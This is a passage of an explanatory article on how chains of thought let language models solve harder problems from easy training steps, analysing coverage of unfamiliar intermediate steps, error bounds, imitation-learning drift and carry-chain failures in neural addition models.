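# Unfamiliar intermediate steps: distribution shift inside chains of thought on harder problems

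## What is the argument that easy steps solve hard problems?

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word, part of a word or a single character) at a time. To produce each token, it runs one pass of computation over all the text so far, including its own output. Every pass uses the same number of layers, so a model that must give the sum of two twenty-digit numbers immediately gets no more layers of computation than it would for 2 + 2.

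A chain of thought is a way around this limit. The model writes intermediate steps before its final answer, reads them back, and builds each step on the earlier ones. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) introduced the technique as a "scratchpad" in *Show Your Work*. To teach a model 29 + 57, they gave it a training text that listed, column by column, the digits still to add, the digits of the answer so far and the current carry, followed by the answer, 86. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the two terms, using "scratchpad" only for a workspace whose entries later steps look up again. Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) treat them as the same thing in *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, and the difference doesn't affect the argument below.

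A model's training distribution is the set of examples it learns from and how often each kind appears. Nye and colleagues trained models on 100,000 sums of numbers with one to eight digits, then tested them on sums of nine-digit and ten-digit numbers, which were outside that distribution. Models trained to answer directly failed completely on these longer sums, while models with a scratchpad did better the larger they were.

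This was a test of length generalization, which means performing correctly on instances longer than any seen in training. *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (2024) defines it formally as training on inputs of length at most *L* and testing on inputs longer than *L*. Length can be the number of digits, but Anil and colleagues prefer to count the changes of state between the start of a problem and its answer, so that the idea applies to proofs and computer programs as well as sums. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) note in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* that the evidence is mixed on whether transformers, the architecture behind most language models, can generalize in this way.

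### Why train on easy problems at all?

Training requires examples with correct answers, which become scarcer as problems get harder. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, cite evidence that people who have or are pursuing a doctorate can get as many as 40% of specialised physics questions wrong, even though the questions have objective answers. Labels for hard problems therefore cost more and contain more mistakes. Problems with long solutions are also rare. Anil and colleagues plotted the lengths of proofs in a public archive of formal mathematics and of solutions in a standard mathematics benchmark, and only a small fraction were long.

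The difficulty is worse for systems that outperform people. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) assumes that people can reliably supervise such a system on easy tasks but not on the hardest ones. It proposes training an evaluator on the easy tasks and using it to grade the harder ones. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes two ways to train a model on work that people cannot grade well. One is to train on something easier to grade and trust the skill to transfer. The other is to break the work into pieces that people can grade.

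How well does skill transfer from easy problems to hard ones? Hase and colleagues fitted open models of up to about 70 billion parameters to easy questions and tested them on hard ones. They scored the result as the share of the available gain that easy training captured:

(Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

The three terms are performance on hard questions after training on easy data, no data and hard data, respectively. The share was usually between 70% and 100%, though it could start to fall once the gap in difficulty was large enough.

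Later work is less encouraging. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, ranked the questions in six benchmarks by how well thousands of existing models had answered them, divided each benchmark into ten bins of rising difficulty, and trained on one bin at a time. Transfer was best between neighbouring bins and weakened with distance, sometimes until the trained model did worse than the untrained one. Part of the disagreement probably comes from how difficulty was measured. Hase and colleagues mostly used human notions of difficulty such as school grade, which Kordi and colleagues found hardly match what models find difficult. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built datasets that lacked some convenient properties of the usual ones, such as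 balanced training sets, and found no technique that did reliably well on them.

These results are mostly about question answering, where a hard question may require knowledge that the easy ones don't. Hase and colleagues suspect that easy examples work by drawing out knowledge the model already has from its earlier training on general text. That explanation gives no particular reason to expect success on problems far beyond that training. For some problems, a more ambitious argument would justify training on easy instances however large the hard ones get.

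### The reduction argument

Suppose that one fixed operation, repeated, solves every instance of a problem. Call it the step rule, and call the information it needs at a given point the intermediate state. An easy instance takes a few applications of the rule, a hard instance takes many. The reduction argument holds that a model reliable on the steps of easy instances can solve the hard ones by taking more such steps. It is a proof by induction:

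1. The first state is right, because the model copies it from the question.
2. Whenever the current state is right, the model's next step produces a right state.
3. So every state is right, including the last, and the answer follows from the last.

The number of steps appears nowhere in this. If the two opening claims hold, the conclusion holds for three steps and for three million.

Writing down the states also helps. Nye and colleagues point out that small inaccuracies can grow from step to step when a model keeps its running result in internal activations, whereas a result written as a token has to be a specific digit. A written carry is 0 or 1, never 0.93, so the state at each step is either right or wrong.

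*On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the argument with a hypothetical model that has seen only products of two single digits, multiplications by ten, and additions. It has never seen 7 · 26, but a chain of thought can still solve it by computing 7 · 2 = 14, then 10 · 14 = 140, then 7 · 6 = 42, then 140 + 42 = 182. Each step is of a kind the model has seen.

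The argument also applies outside arithmetic. In *Why think step by step?*, Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) consider the question of what the climate is like in the capital of France. A page about France names Paris, and a page about Paris describes its climate, but few pages mention both France and its capital's climate. A model that first writes down "Paris" can use two facts it has seen often instead of one connection it has rarely seen. They also trained small transformers on artificial data in which each example showed only some of a hundred linked variables. Intermediate steps improved the models' estimates only when those examples grouped variables that influence each other strongly. The gain depended on every link in the chain being well represented in the training data.

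### Adding 47 and 85, and then something longer

Column addition is the cleanest test case because the rule is familiar. You work from right to left, starting with a carry of 0. In each column, you add the two digits and the carry, write the last digit of the total, and carry 1 if the total is ten or more.

For 47 + 85, the units column holds 7, 5 and a carry of 0. These add to 12, which gives a digit of 2 and a carry of 1. The tens column holds 4, 8 and the carry of 1. These add to 13, which gives a digit of 3 and a carry of 1. No digits remain, so the last carry becomes the leading 1 and the answer is 132.

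Now take 604,918,273,547 + 238,407,659,185. The rule does not change, and the work looks like this:

| Column, from the right | Digits | Carry in | Total | Write | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7, 5 | 0 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4, 8 | 1 | 13 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 5, 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 4 | 3, 9 | 0 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 7, 5 | 1 | 13 | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | 2, 6 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 7 | 8, 7 | 0 | 15 | 5 | 1 |
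| 8 | 1, 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 9 | 9, 4 | 0 | 13 | 3 | 1 |
| 10 | 4, 8 | 1 | 13 | 3 | 1 |
| 11 | 0, 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 12 | 6, 2 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

Reading the written digits from the bottom up gives 843,325,932,732. Columns 1 and 2 repeat the addition 47 + 85, and column 10 repeats the tens column of that sum, adding 4, 8 and a carry of 1.

Such repeats are bound to happen because a column has only 200 possible states (10 upper digits × 10 lower digits × 2 carries). There are about 10²⁴ pairs of numbers with up to twelve digits, but every column in their sums is in one of those 200 states, as is every column in a fifty-digit sum.

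Short sums are enough to show all 200 states. The units column never receives a carry, so the hundred sums of two single digits cover the hundred states with a carry of 0. Sums of two numbers below 100 cover the other hundred (counting a missing digit as 0), because the units column can carry into the tens column. Of the 100 possible pairs of units digits, 45 add up to ten or more, so each state with a carry of 1 appears in 45 of the 10,000 such sums. In a random draw of 3,000 of these sums, the chance that at least one of the 200 states is missing is well under one in a thousand. Nye and colleagues used more than thirty times as many examples, most of them longer.

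By this argument, a model trained on two-digit addition has already seen every input that a single step of fifty-digit addition could involve. Xiao and Liu (2024), in *A Theory for Length Generalization in Learning to Reason*, prove a result of this form: if a single step has only finitely many possible inputs, and training has shown all of them, there is a learned step function that solves an instance of any size when applied repeatedly in the right order.

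### What the argument takes for granted

The reduction argument has three premises.

The argument holds only if the step rule is the same for easy and hard instances. Column addition meets this condition by definition, but many real problems do not. For example, a harder theorem may need an idea that no easier proof contains, and then more steps of the familiar kind will not prove it.

Errors must also be rare enough for the number of steps. The induction assumes that every step is right, which no trained model quite achieves. If a model gets each column right 99.9% of the time, and its errors are independent, it completes a fifty-column sum correctly about 95% of the time and a thousand-column sum about 37% of the time. Most people who make the argument readily concede this.

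The remaining premise is coverage, meaning that every step input on a hard instance must resemble one seen in training. A step input is everything the model reads when it produces a step, namely the state, the question and the trace so far. This premise usually goes unstated. Nye and colleagues listed four advantages of scratchpads (as much computation as the problem needs, a place to store results, less compounding of small errors, and mistakes that a person can inspect) but set no condition on how familiar the steps must be. The limit they did mention was that the whole trace had to fit into 512 tokens. More theoretical work does state the condition. Zhang and colleagues say the benefit of a chain of thought depends on the questions it generates being distributed like those in training.

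The model has to find each state in the text, which is easy to overlook when the rule and the 200 states stay the same. The tens column of 47 + 85 and column 10 of the longer sum have identical states. In the short sum, the model has to pick out the 4 and the 8 from four digits, with one column of work already written. In the long one, it has to pick them out from twenty-four digits, with nine columns of work written, and a model trained on two-digit addition has never read anything of that kind. The rule would give the same output in both places, but whether the model does is an empirical question that the count of 200 does not settle. A difference like this one, in what the model reads while the step rule stays the same, is a step-level distribution shift.

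Harder problems can produce unfamiliar intermediate steps in at least three ways. First, values can grow, so a procedure that adds whole running totals in one step has to handle a total with more digits than any it was trained on. Second, carry chains (runs of adjacent columns through which one carry passes) can lengthen. A single carry may pass through dozens of columns in a fifty-digit sum, but through at most three in a three-digit sum. Third, the stack of unfinished operations can deepen and the written trace can lengthen, as they do with heavily nested brackets. The item needed for the next step may then be further back, among more text that resembles it, than it ever was in training.

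## What does the argument assume about each step?

The reduction argument assumes that the step inputs of hard instances resemble those of easy ones. A bound derived from basic probability shows how similar they must be and how much a small difference affects the result.

### A bound on the chance of any mistake

Suppose a model gets a step wrong with probability ε when the step input comes from its training distribution, which contains only easy instances. Take hard instances that need T steps each, write out their correct trajectories, and collect every step input along them. Pick a number C. Call a step input unfamiliar if it is more than C times as common in this collection as in training, or if it never occurs in training at all. Let δ be the unfamiliar fraction of the collection. The bound then follows in four steps:

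1. A familiar input is at most C times as common on the hard instances as in training. The familiar inputs that the model gets wrong therefore make up at most Cε of the collection.
2. Training says little or nothing about the unfamiliar inputs, so assume the worst, that the model fails on all of them. They make up δ of the collection.
3. Averaged over the T positions, the model therefore errs on at most Cε + δ of the step inputs on correct trajectories.
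4. If the model makes any mistake on an instance, it makes a first one. Everything before the first mistake is right, so the model was reading a step input from the correct trajectory when it made it. Adding up the T places where the first mistake could fall gives

P(any mistake) ≤ T(Cε + δ)

Multiplying per-step accuracies together, as in the usual calculation of accumulated error, requires the errors to be independent. This bound doesn't.

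Suppose T = 50, ε = 0.00001 and C = 10. If every step input is familiar, δ is 0 and the bound is 50 × 0.0001 = 0.005, so the model solves at least 99.5% of the hard instances. If one step input in a hundred is unfamiliar, δ is 0.01 and the bound is 50 × 0.0101 = 0.505. A model that makes one mistake in 100,000 easy steps could then fail on about half of the hard instances. More practice on easy instances would barely change this, because it lowers ε but not δ. Cutting ε a hundredfold lowers the bound only from 0.505 to 0.50005.

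The 0.505 is a worst case, because the model may get many unfamiliar steps right and unfamiliar steps may cluster in a few instances. If each step is unfamiliar with probability 0.01, independently of the others, about 39% of the fifty-step instances contain at least one such step. If all the unfamiliar steps fall in one instance out of every hundred, at most 1% of instances fail because of them. So the failure rate on hard instances depends both on δ and on whether the unfamiliar steps are spread across many instances or concentrated in a few.

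It is also hard to establish that ε is small. If a model makes no mistakes on 10,000 easy steps, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that ε is below about 0.0003. With C = 10 and T = 50, the bound is then about 0.15, even if every step is familiar.

### Which inputs count as the same?

The bound says nothing about when two step inputs are the same input, and column addition shows how much depends on that.

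Suppose first that only the state matters, meaning the two digits and the carry, and that the model trains on sums of two random numbers below 100. Only the tens column can receive a carry, and it does so 45% of the time, so each of the hundred states with a carry of 1 makes up 0.225% of the training columns. In random fifty-digit sums, about 49% of columns receive a carry, so each of these states makes up about 0.49% of columns, 2.2 times its share in training. The states without a carry are rarer in the long sums than in training. With C = 2.2, therefore, δ is 0, and a model with ε = 0.00001 fails on at most about 0.1% of fifty-digit sums.

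Now suppose that each step depends on the whole text. No training text contains a fifty-digit number, so every step input on the hard instances is unfamiliar and δ is 1. The bound is then at least 50, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

The right count of states for a given model depends on which parts of the text affect its output. If the model finds the two digits and the carry and ignores everything else, the count of 200 is correct. If it finds digits by their distance from the start of the text, that distance is also part of the input, and long sums contain distances that never appeared in training. Coverage therefore depends on the problem, the format of the trace and how the model reads it.

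Theoretical accounts often rely on assumptions about how each step behaves. Wang, Dong and Lei (2026), in *When does Chain-of-Thought Help*, treat reasoning as a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one. For each state, their idealised reasoner counts which states follow it in the worked examples in its prompt, then predicts the most frequent one. If every step follows the same rule, a worked example with T steps provides T observations of that rule, so the number of examples needed falls by a factor of roughly T. If the rule changes from step to step, this gain disappears.

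Both results require every state to occur with some minimum probability, and the number of examples needed rises at least in inverse proportion to that minimum. A reasoner of this kind can't learn what follows a state it hardly ever sees. Wang and colleagues state this coverage condition explicitly, but their states are a small, finite set of abstractions from the text, so a carry in the fiftieth column is the same state as a carry in the second. Their analysis therefore leaves out the difficulty of finding the state in a longer text.

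*Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) mainly analyzes a setting where the whole problem is new, but every step comes from a distribution that the training data covers, and one predictor handles all the steps. In this setting, one term in the gap between training and test performance grows only as √(T/n), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of training samples for each kind of step. Four times as many steps would double that term. The paper gives a separate result for steps whose distribution differs between training and test. The reduction argument tends to rely on the favorable result from the main setting, even for problems where nobody has checked that the step distributions match.

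### Oracle-trajectory risk and trajectory-mismatch risk

Zhang and colleagues give a more general analysis, which also covers errors of different sizes. They divide a chain of thought into an answer map, which takes a question and returns an answer, and a chain rule, which takes the original question and all the questions and answers so far and returns the next question. In their 7 · 26 example, the chain rule produces the four smaller questions, from 7 · 2 to 140 + 42, and the model supplies the answers.

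The reasoning risk is the average loss on the final answer, and Zhang and colleagues prove that it is at most the sum of two quantities:

- The oracle-trajectory risk is the model's loss on the last question of the correct trajectory, here 140 + 42.
- The trajectory-mismatch risk is the difference between the model's answer to the last question it reached by its own steps and its answer to the last question of the correct trajectory.

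Suppose the model computes 7 · 2 as 15 and gets everything else right. It then computes 10 · 15 = 150, 7 · 6 = 42, and 150 + 42 = 192. Given 140 + 42, it would have answered 182, so its oracle-trajectory risk on this problem is zero and the whole error of 10 is trajectory mismatch.

Keeping the oracle-trajectory risk low is a domain adaptation problem, in which a model learns from one distribution and has to perform on another. The relevant bound on this risk is the sum of the model's risk on its training questions, a discrepancy between the training questions and the last questions of the hard problems, and the lowest combined risk that any single model in the class could achieve on both. The discrepancy is the largest difference, over all pairs of models in the class, between how much the two models disagree on the training questions and how much they disagree on the new ones. It is small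 only if models that agree on the training questions also roughly agree on the new ones.

The oracle-trajectory risk covers only the last question. A model that adds perfectly but cannot multiply has an oracle-trajectory risk of zero on 7 · 26. Its failure on 7 · 2 enters the sum as trajectory mismatch, even though that question lies on the correct trajectory and the model had made no earlier mistake. A close match between training questions and last questions is therefore no evidence that the steps in between are familiar. This is why the coverage bound includes every step.

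Zhang and colleagues prove a no-free-lunch theorem showing that the trajectory-mismatch risk can be as large as the loss allows, even when the oracle-trajectory risk is zero and the model's answer to every possible question is within a tiny distance of the truth. To rule this out, the model, the loss and the chain rule must all be stable, meaning that a small change in input produces a proportionately limited change in output.

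One of their constructions uses a chain rule that branches. The correct answer to the first question is 0, and the chain rule moves on to question 1 if the model's answer is exactly 0 and to a distant question otherwise. Suppose the model is off by at most 0.1 on every question and the maximum loss is 1. The model answers 0.1 instead of 0, the chain rule sends it to question 201, and it answers that question correctly with 20. The right final answer was 0, so a small error on the first question has led to the maximum loss because the chain rule branches. Real procedures often contain such conditions, such as stopping when the remainder is zero or swapping two items if the left one is larger.

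If everything is stable, the errors grow at a rate that Zhang and colleagues work out exactly. Let *a* be the largest factor by which the model can magnify a change in its question, and *b* the largest factor by which a step of the chain rule can magnify a change in the earlier questions and answers. In most cases, the amplification factor for a chain of K questions is a sum of K − 1 terms:

1 + *ab* + (*ab*)² + … + (*ab*)^(K−2)

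For a chain of 50 questions, this works out as follows:

| *a* | *b* | Amplification factor | Growth with the number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | bounded |
| 1 | 1 | 49 | linear |
| 1.1 | 1 | 1,057 | exponential |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 149 | exponential, although *ab* is below 1 |

The last row is an exception to the simple sum. The chain rule can copy an earlier question into a later one without passing it through the model, so an error can grow by a factor of *b* each time without the model ever damping it.

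The bound on the trajectory-mismatch risk is proportional to this factor multiplied by the largest gap between the model's answer and the true answer over all possible inputs. Accuracy on easy steps doesn't establish how large that gap is, because accuracy is an average over inputs that were common in training, while the gap is a maximum that includes inputs no easy instance produces. Using the worst case is reasonable, since a model that has left the correct trajectory could meet almost any question. But it means that testing on easy instances can't establish the guarantee, however many are used.

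For symbolic steps, the bound is weaker still. A carry is either right or wrong, so there are no small gaps. If any two different strings are at distance 1, a single error on any input makes the largest gap 1. The bound on the probability of a wrong answer is then at least K − 1, which is uninformative for a chain of two or more questions. The coverage bound is more useful here because it ignores what happens after the first mistake and counts the instance as a failure.

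Two of the assumptions in this analysis matter for language models. The first is that the chain rule is available at test time, so the model never has to work out which question comes next. In a written sum, working out which column comes next is much of what gets harder as the sum gets longer. The second is that the procedure leads to the right answer when every step is correct. Otherwise there is a third risk, which can be arbitrarily large and corresponds to a step rule that doesn't fit the hard instances.

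### Many rules agree on the short inputs

The coverage bound assumes that a model always fails on inputs absent from training, which seems too pessimistic because people who learn addition on short numbers do extend it to long ones. The training examples alone don't determine that extension, though. Xiao and Liu (2025), in *Generalizing Reasoning Problems to Longer Lengths*, prove that for any function on inputs of up to N tokens, infinitely many functions on longer inputs agree with it whenever the extra positions are blank. Adding a small term that depends on the extra token and vanishes when that token is blank gives one such function, and there are infinitely many such terms. The result can be as smooth as the original, so a preference for smooth functions doesn't pick out the right extension.

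In column addition, for example, the correct rule after the units column is to take the next digits to the left. A different rule is to take the leading digits of the two numbers. In 47 + 85 both rules select 4 and 8, and they agree on every other sum of two-digit numbers. In 604,918,273,547 + 238,407,659,185, the correct rule selects 4 and 8 and the other selects 6 and 2. Training only on two-digit sums gives no evidence for one rule over the other. Training on longer numbers would rule out this particular mistake, but the theorem applies at every length, so some wrong extension always fits the training data. In the terms of Zhang and colleagues, any class of models that contains both rules has a large discrepancy between short sums and long ones.

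The short examples alone are not enough to favour the right extension, so Xiao and Liu propose a condition on how the steps are written, called (n, r)-consistency. Each step rewrites one line of text into the next. To predict one position of the new line, a model can use at most n windows on the old line, each r tokens wide, with one centred on that position. These windows are a consistent context if they always lead to the same output at that position, whatever instance they appear in and however far apart they are. A procedure is (n, r)-consistent if every position in every step has such a context.

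Their one-line scheme for addition fails this condition. It writes a question mark for a carry of 0 and a dollar sign for a carry of 1. After the units column of 123 + 567, the line is

```
123+567= $0
```

The next digit to write is 9, because 2 + 6 + 1 = 9. The obvious three windows are "123", "567" and the one around the dollar sign. Now take 12342 + 45678 at the same stage:

```
12342+45678= $0
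```

The same three windows appear here, since 12342 contains "123" and 45678 contains "567". But the next digits to add are 4 and 7, which make 12 with the carry, so the model must now write 2, a different output for the same windows. Wider windows have the same problem with longer numbers. Nothing near a digit in the middle of a long number marks it as the next one to add, so the model must match the number of digits already written against a position in each number, and no fixed-width window is wide enough for that comparison at every length.

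The two-line scheme puts the missing information into the text. A second line carries the tag I under the digit to take from the first number, J under the digit to take from the second, and K under the place to write:

```
1 2 3 + 5 6 7 =   $ 0
  I       J       K

1 2 3 4 2 + 4 5 6 7 8 =   $ 0
      I           J       K
```

The windows now include the tags. A window with "123" and an I under the 2 occurs in the first sum but not in the second, where the I is under a 4. Whenever the tagged cells contain 2, 6 and a carry of 1, the output is 9, however long the numbers are. Xiao and Liu classify this scheme as (3, 3)-consistent.

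A model needs to have seen only 200 cases in training if it attends only to the three tagged cells, which alone determine the digit to write. If its output also depends on the neighbouring cells in each three-token window, there are about two million combinations, even without counting columns near the ends of the numbers. (Each number contributes a thousand possible triples of digits, and the carry into the previous column doubles the total.) Short sums can still cover all of these combinations, but either the training set has to be much larger or the model has to learn that the neighbours are irrelevant.

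Xiao and Liu prove that for any (n, r)-consistent procedure, there is a transformer with n layers that produces every next step correctly at any length. In their hand-built construction, a layer with a narrow view reads the window around each position, later layers search for the matching windows, and a lookup table turns the completed context into an output. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but they say explicitly that it doesn't show training will find them. They also don't claim that (n, r)-consistency is necessary, or that every reasoning problem has a procedure that satisfies it. Their trained models extended to longer problems but lost accuracy at the longest lengths, so the format alone doesn't determine how a model reads a long trace.

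### Shift from harder instances and shift from earlier mistakes

The coverage bound includes only unfamiliar inputs that lie on correct trajectories. These arise because the instance is harder, even if the model has made no mistakes. A model can also create unfamiliar inputs by making a mistake and then reading it back.

An error in one step does not always make the next step's input unfamiliar. Suppose a model adding 47 + 85 writes a carry of 0 after the units column instead of 1. The tens column now holds 4, 8 and a carry of 0, which is an ordinary state, so the model adds it correctly and gets 122 rather than 132. But if the model skips a column, the number of digits it has written no longer matches its place in the question. No correct training trace contains that mismatch, and the model has had no practice continuing from it.

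Researchers in imitation learning, where a system learns by copying an expert's actions, have studied this second kind of shift for decades. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) credits Pomerleau with first observing it in 1989. A learner may copy a human driver almost perfectly on recorded data, then drift slightly off course when it drives by itself. It now sees the road from a position the human was never in, and the recordings contain no example of how to recover. Its error on held-out recordings is therefore a poor measure of how well it drives.

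Suppose a learner errs with probability ε on the states that the expert visits. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that its total error can grow with the square of the number of steps, T. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an informal version of the proof. The first mistake may come at any step with probability about ε, and every later step may then be wrong too. A mistake at step 1 can make all T steps wrong, a mistake at step 2 can make T − 1 wrong, and so on, so the expected total is at most about T²ε.

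For T = 50 and ε = 0.00001, the quadratic bound, T²ε, is at most 0.025 wrong steps per attempt on average. The linear bound, Tε, is at most a 0.0005 chance of making any mistake in an attempt. The linear bound is the relevant one for a sum that is either right or wrong. The quadratic bound matters when partial success has value, or when the model could notice a mistake and repair it.

The quadratic growth does occur in some problems. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen in which the learner takes the correct previous output as input during training but its own previous output at test time. The expected number of mistakes is that of a chain in which one slip makes all later outputs wrong until another slip makes them right again. With T = 50 and ε = 0.01,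 this gives about 9.4 wrong outputs, against 0.5 if slips did not affect later outputs.

Ross and colleagues also proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). It runs the current learner, records the states the learner reaches, gets the right action for each from the expert, adds these examples to the earlier ones, and trains again on the whole set. After enough rounds, the training data include the states that the learner's own mistakes lead to. The extra cost is then at most about uTε, where ε is now the error on the learner's own states and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on.

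If the expert could recover within a few steps, u is small and the total error grows linearly. If a single wrong action can't be corrected, u can be as large as T and the growth is quadratic again. This fits the later proof in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* that, in the worst case, access to an expert during training gives no improvement over plain copying.

For a written chain of thought, two tests separate the shift caused by harder instances from the shift caused by the model's own earlier mistakes. In the first, the model gets a correct trace of a hard instance up to some step and produces only the next step, and the test repeats this at every position. If the model errs more often than on correct traces of easy instances, the harder instances are responsible, since the text contains none of its earlier mistakes. In the second, the model continues from its own output.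 Any further rise in the error rate at later steps comes from its earlier mistakes.

DAgger on easy instances collects the unusual states a model reaches when it makes mistakes on short sums, and trains it to continue from them. It doesn't collect step inputs from fifty-digit sums, because short sums never produce them, even when the model makes mistakes. A model could therefore recover well from its own mistakes on short problems and still have the same δ on long ones.

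## Why do long carries cause errors?

Long carries are the easiest unfamiliar step inputs to study because the carry rule is simple and anyone can calculate how often random training examples contain them.

When two numbers are added, a column whose digits total ten or more always sends a carry to the left, and one whose digits total eight or less never does. A column that totals exactly nine sends a carry only if it receives one. A carry therefore starts in a column that totals ten or more and travels left through an unbroken run of nines. In 55,555 + 44,448, the units total 13 and the other four columns each total nine, so the carry from the units passes through all four. A model that drops this carry writes 99,993 instead of 100,003.

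### How often random sums contain a long carry

Of the 100 pairs of digits, 45 total ten or more and always produce a carry, 45 total eight or less and never do, and 10 total nine and produce one only if a carry comes in. A column of random digits therefore passes a carry on with probability 1/10, and *k* given columns in a row all do so with probability 10⁻ᵏ. In binary, two of the four pairs of bits pass a carry on, so the probability is 2⁻ᵏ.

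Now take a million random ten-digit sums and look for carries that pass through six or more columns. Such a carry must start in one of the four lowest columns, because a higher start leaves fewer than six columns to pass through. The starting column totals ten or more with probability 0.45, and the next six all total nine with probability one in a million. The expected number is

4 × 0.45 × 10⁻⁶ × 1,000,000 = 1.8

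A model that trains on these million sums sees about two such carries, and about one training set in six contains none.

Testing on longer random numbers barely helps to detect these errors. A carry through six or more columns has 94 possible starting places in a hundred-digit sum, so it appears in about one random sum in 24,000. A model that failed only on those sums would still score about 99.996%, and one that failed on every carry through four or more columns would score above 99.5%. In the coverage bound, the unfamiliar fraction δ is therefore tiny when the hard instances are random and large when someone picks them for their carries. Numbers in actual use are not random either. For example, a counter that rolls over from 9,999,999 produces a carry through six columns.

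### The Neural GPU

Kaiser and Sutskever (2015), in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*, introduced a network that loads a whole problem into a grid of memory cells, applies the same small update to the grid once for every symbol in the input, and then reads off all the digits of the answer together. They trained it on binary numbers of up to 20 bits, and their best models made no errors on addition or multiplication when tested on numbers of up to 2,000 bits. The best competing model on addition got 88% of 100-bit sums right and none of the 200-bit ones.

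A random test would seldom include a long carry, because two random 2,000-bit numbers produce a carry through twenty or more columns only about once in 2,100 sums. The network could therefore look as if it had learned the addition algorithm itself, even if it failed on long carries.

In *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016) tested trained models on sums built to contain long carries. The models got more than 99% of random sums right at lengths far beyond training, even when a single wrong digit in a hundred counted as a failure. But they typically failed when a carry ran beyond about 20 columns in binary or about 6 in decimal. Carries of these two lengths are about equally rare in random sums, because 2²⁰ and 10⁶ are both about a million. This suggests that the limit depended much more on how often carries of that length appeared in training than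 on the length itself.

The network had enough computation to carry across the whole number, since each round of updates moves information at least one cell along the grid and there are as many rounds as symbols. The researchers also tried adding long carries to the training data, but this only raised the limit to about the length of the longest carries in that data. The training numbers had 20 digits, so their carries were at most about that long, and the resulting models usually handled carries of length 20 but not 30.

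The length of carry a model could handle depended heavily on chance. Price and colleagues trained a decimal addition model 1,121 times, changing only the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and the order of its examples. They then found the carry length at which each model began to fail more than half the time. That length was between 7 and 9 digits for 94% of the models and at least 33 for another 5.5%, with a maximum of 112. This variation is what one would expect from Xiao and Liu's theorem that many rules agree on short inputs, because the training examples didn't determine how to handle long carries and so left it to chance. Retraining until a good model turns up is impractical. Price and colleagues estimated very roughly that a model good for 1,000 digits would take 200 million attempts, and a power law through the figures they quote still gives a few million.

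Errors on long carries were also harder to fix than errors on other rare inputs. Models that multiplied random 100-digit numbers almost perfectly could fail on 2 × 2 when each 2 had 99 zeros in front of it. Models trained with different seeds failed on different examples of this kind, so averaging several models could remove these errors. Averaging can't fix the errors on long carries, because all of the models failed on them.

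These older results come from a network that produces an entire sum at once, without writing intermediate steps, as a transformer does when it answers directly.

### How small transformers handle a carry

A transformer that answers without a chain of thought usually writes the leading digit first, because that is how people write numbers. In 55,555 + 44,448 = 100,003, the leading 1 depends on the units digits, which sum to 13. The other four columns each sum to 9, so the carry passes through all of them. The network has to account for all five columns in a single pass to write the first digit.

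Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, worked out how a one-layer transformer deals with this. For a typical answer digit, the model uses three attention heads, the components that fetch information from elsewhere in the text:

- The first reads the digit's own column and adds its two digits, ignoring any carry.
- The second reads the next column to the right and finds whether it totals ten or more, exactly nine, or less.
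- The third reads the column after that and finds whether it totals ten or more.

The rest of the layer combines the three results, apparently with a memorized table of 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 cases, though the researchers did not confirm this by experiment. The method works for 45 + 55 = 100, where the carry passes through one column that sums to nine. It fails for 445 + 555 = 1,000. To write the leading 1, the model needs information from the hundreds, tens and units, but its heads stop at the tens and no other component looks further. Quirke and Barez had made such cases more frequent in the training data, but the model still failed on them, so coverage alone was not enough.

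More layers remove this obstacle, at least for numbers of a fixed size. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, trained models with two or three layers on 5- to 15-digit addition and subtraction. Early versions failed on long runs of carries, so the researchers added more such runs to the training data. Of 46 models, 29 then made fewer than ten errors in a million test questions, and the accurate ones solved sums such as 5,555,555,555 + 4,444,444,448.

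The researchers found that these models label each column 1 (sends a carry), 0 (does not) or U (uncertain, because it totals nine). To find the carry out of a group of columns, the models start from the left and replace each U with the label of the next column. For 555 + 448, the labels are U, U, 1. The first U takes the value of the second, and the second takes the value 1, so the answer starts with a 1. The process always ends because nothing carries into the units column, so that column is never uncertain. To test this, Quirke and colleagues swapped in internal activity from a sum that differed only in the deciding carry. Only the answer digit that depended on that carry changed.

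The accurate models handled every carry length possible at their number size because the researchers included those carries in the training data. This agrees with the Neural GPU result at length 20 but gives no evidence about length 30.

Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, found that two-layer models that read the whole input at once split addition between their layers in a similar way. The first layer mostly adds the digits in each position, and the second determines which positions need a carry and adds it. He also reported suggestive evidence of the same arrangement in three 7-billion-parameter language models.

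### One digit of lookahead

General-purpose language models learn addition from the sums that happen to appear in their training text, which nobody deliberately enriches with carry cascades. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, argue that such models look only one digit ahead when they answer directly. They tested Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B, all small models released in 2023 or 2024.

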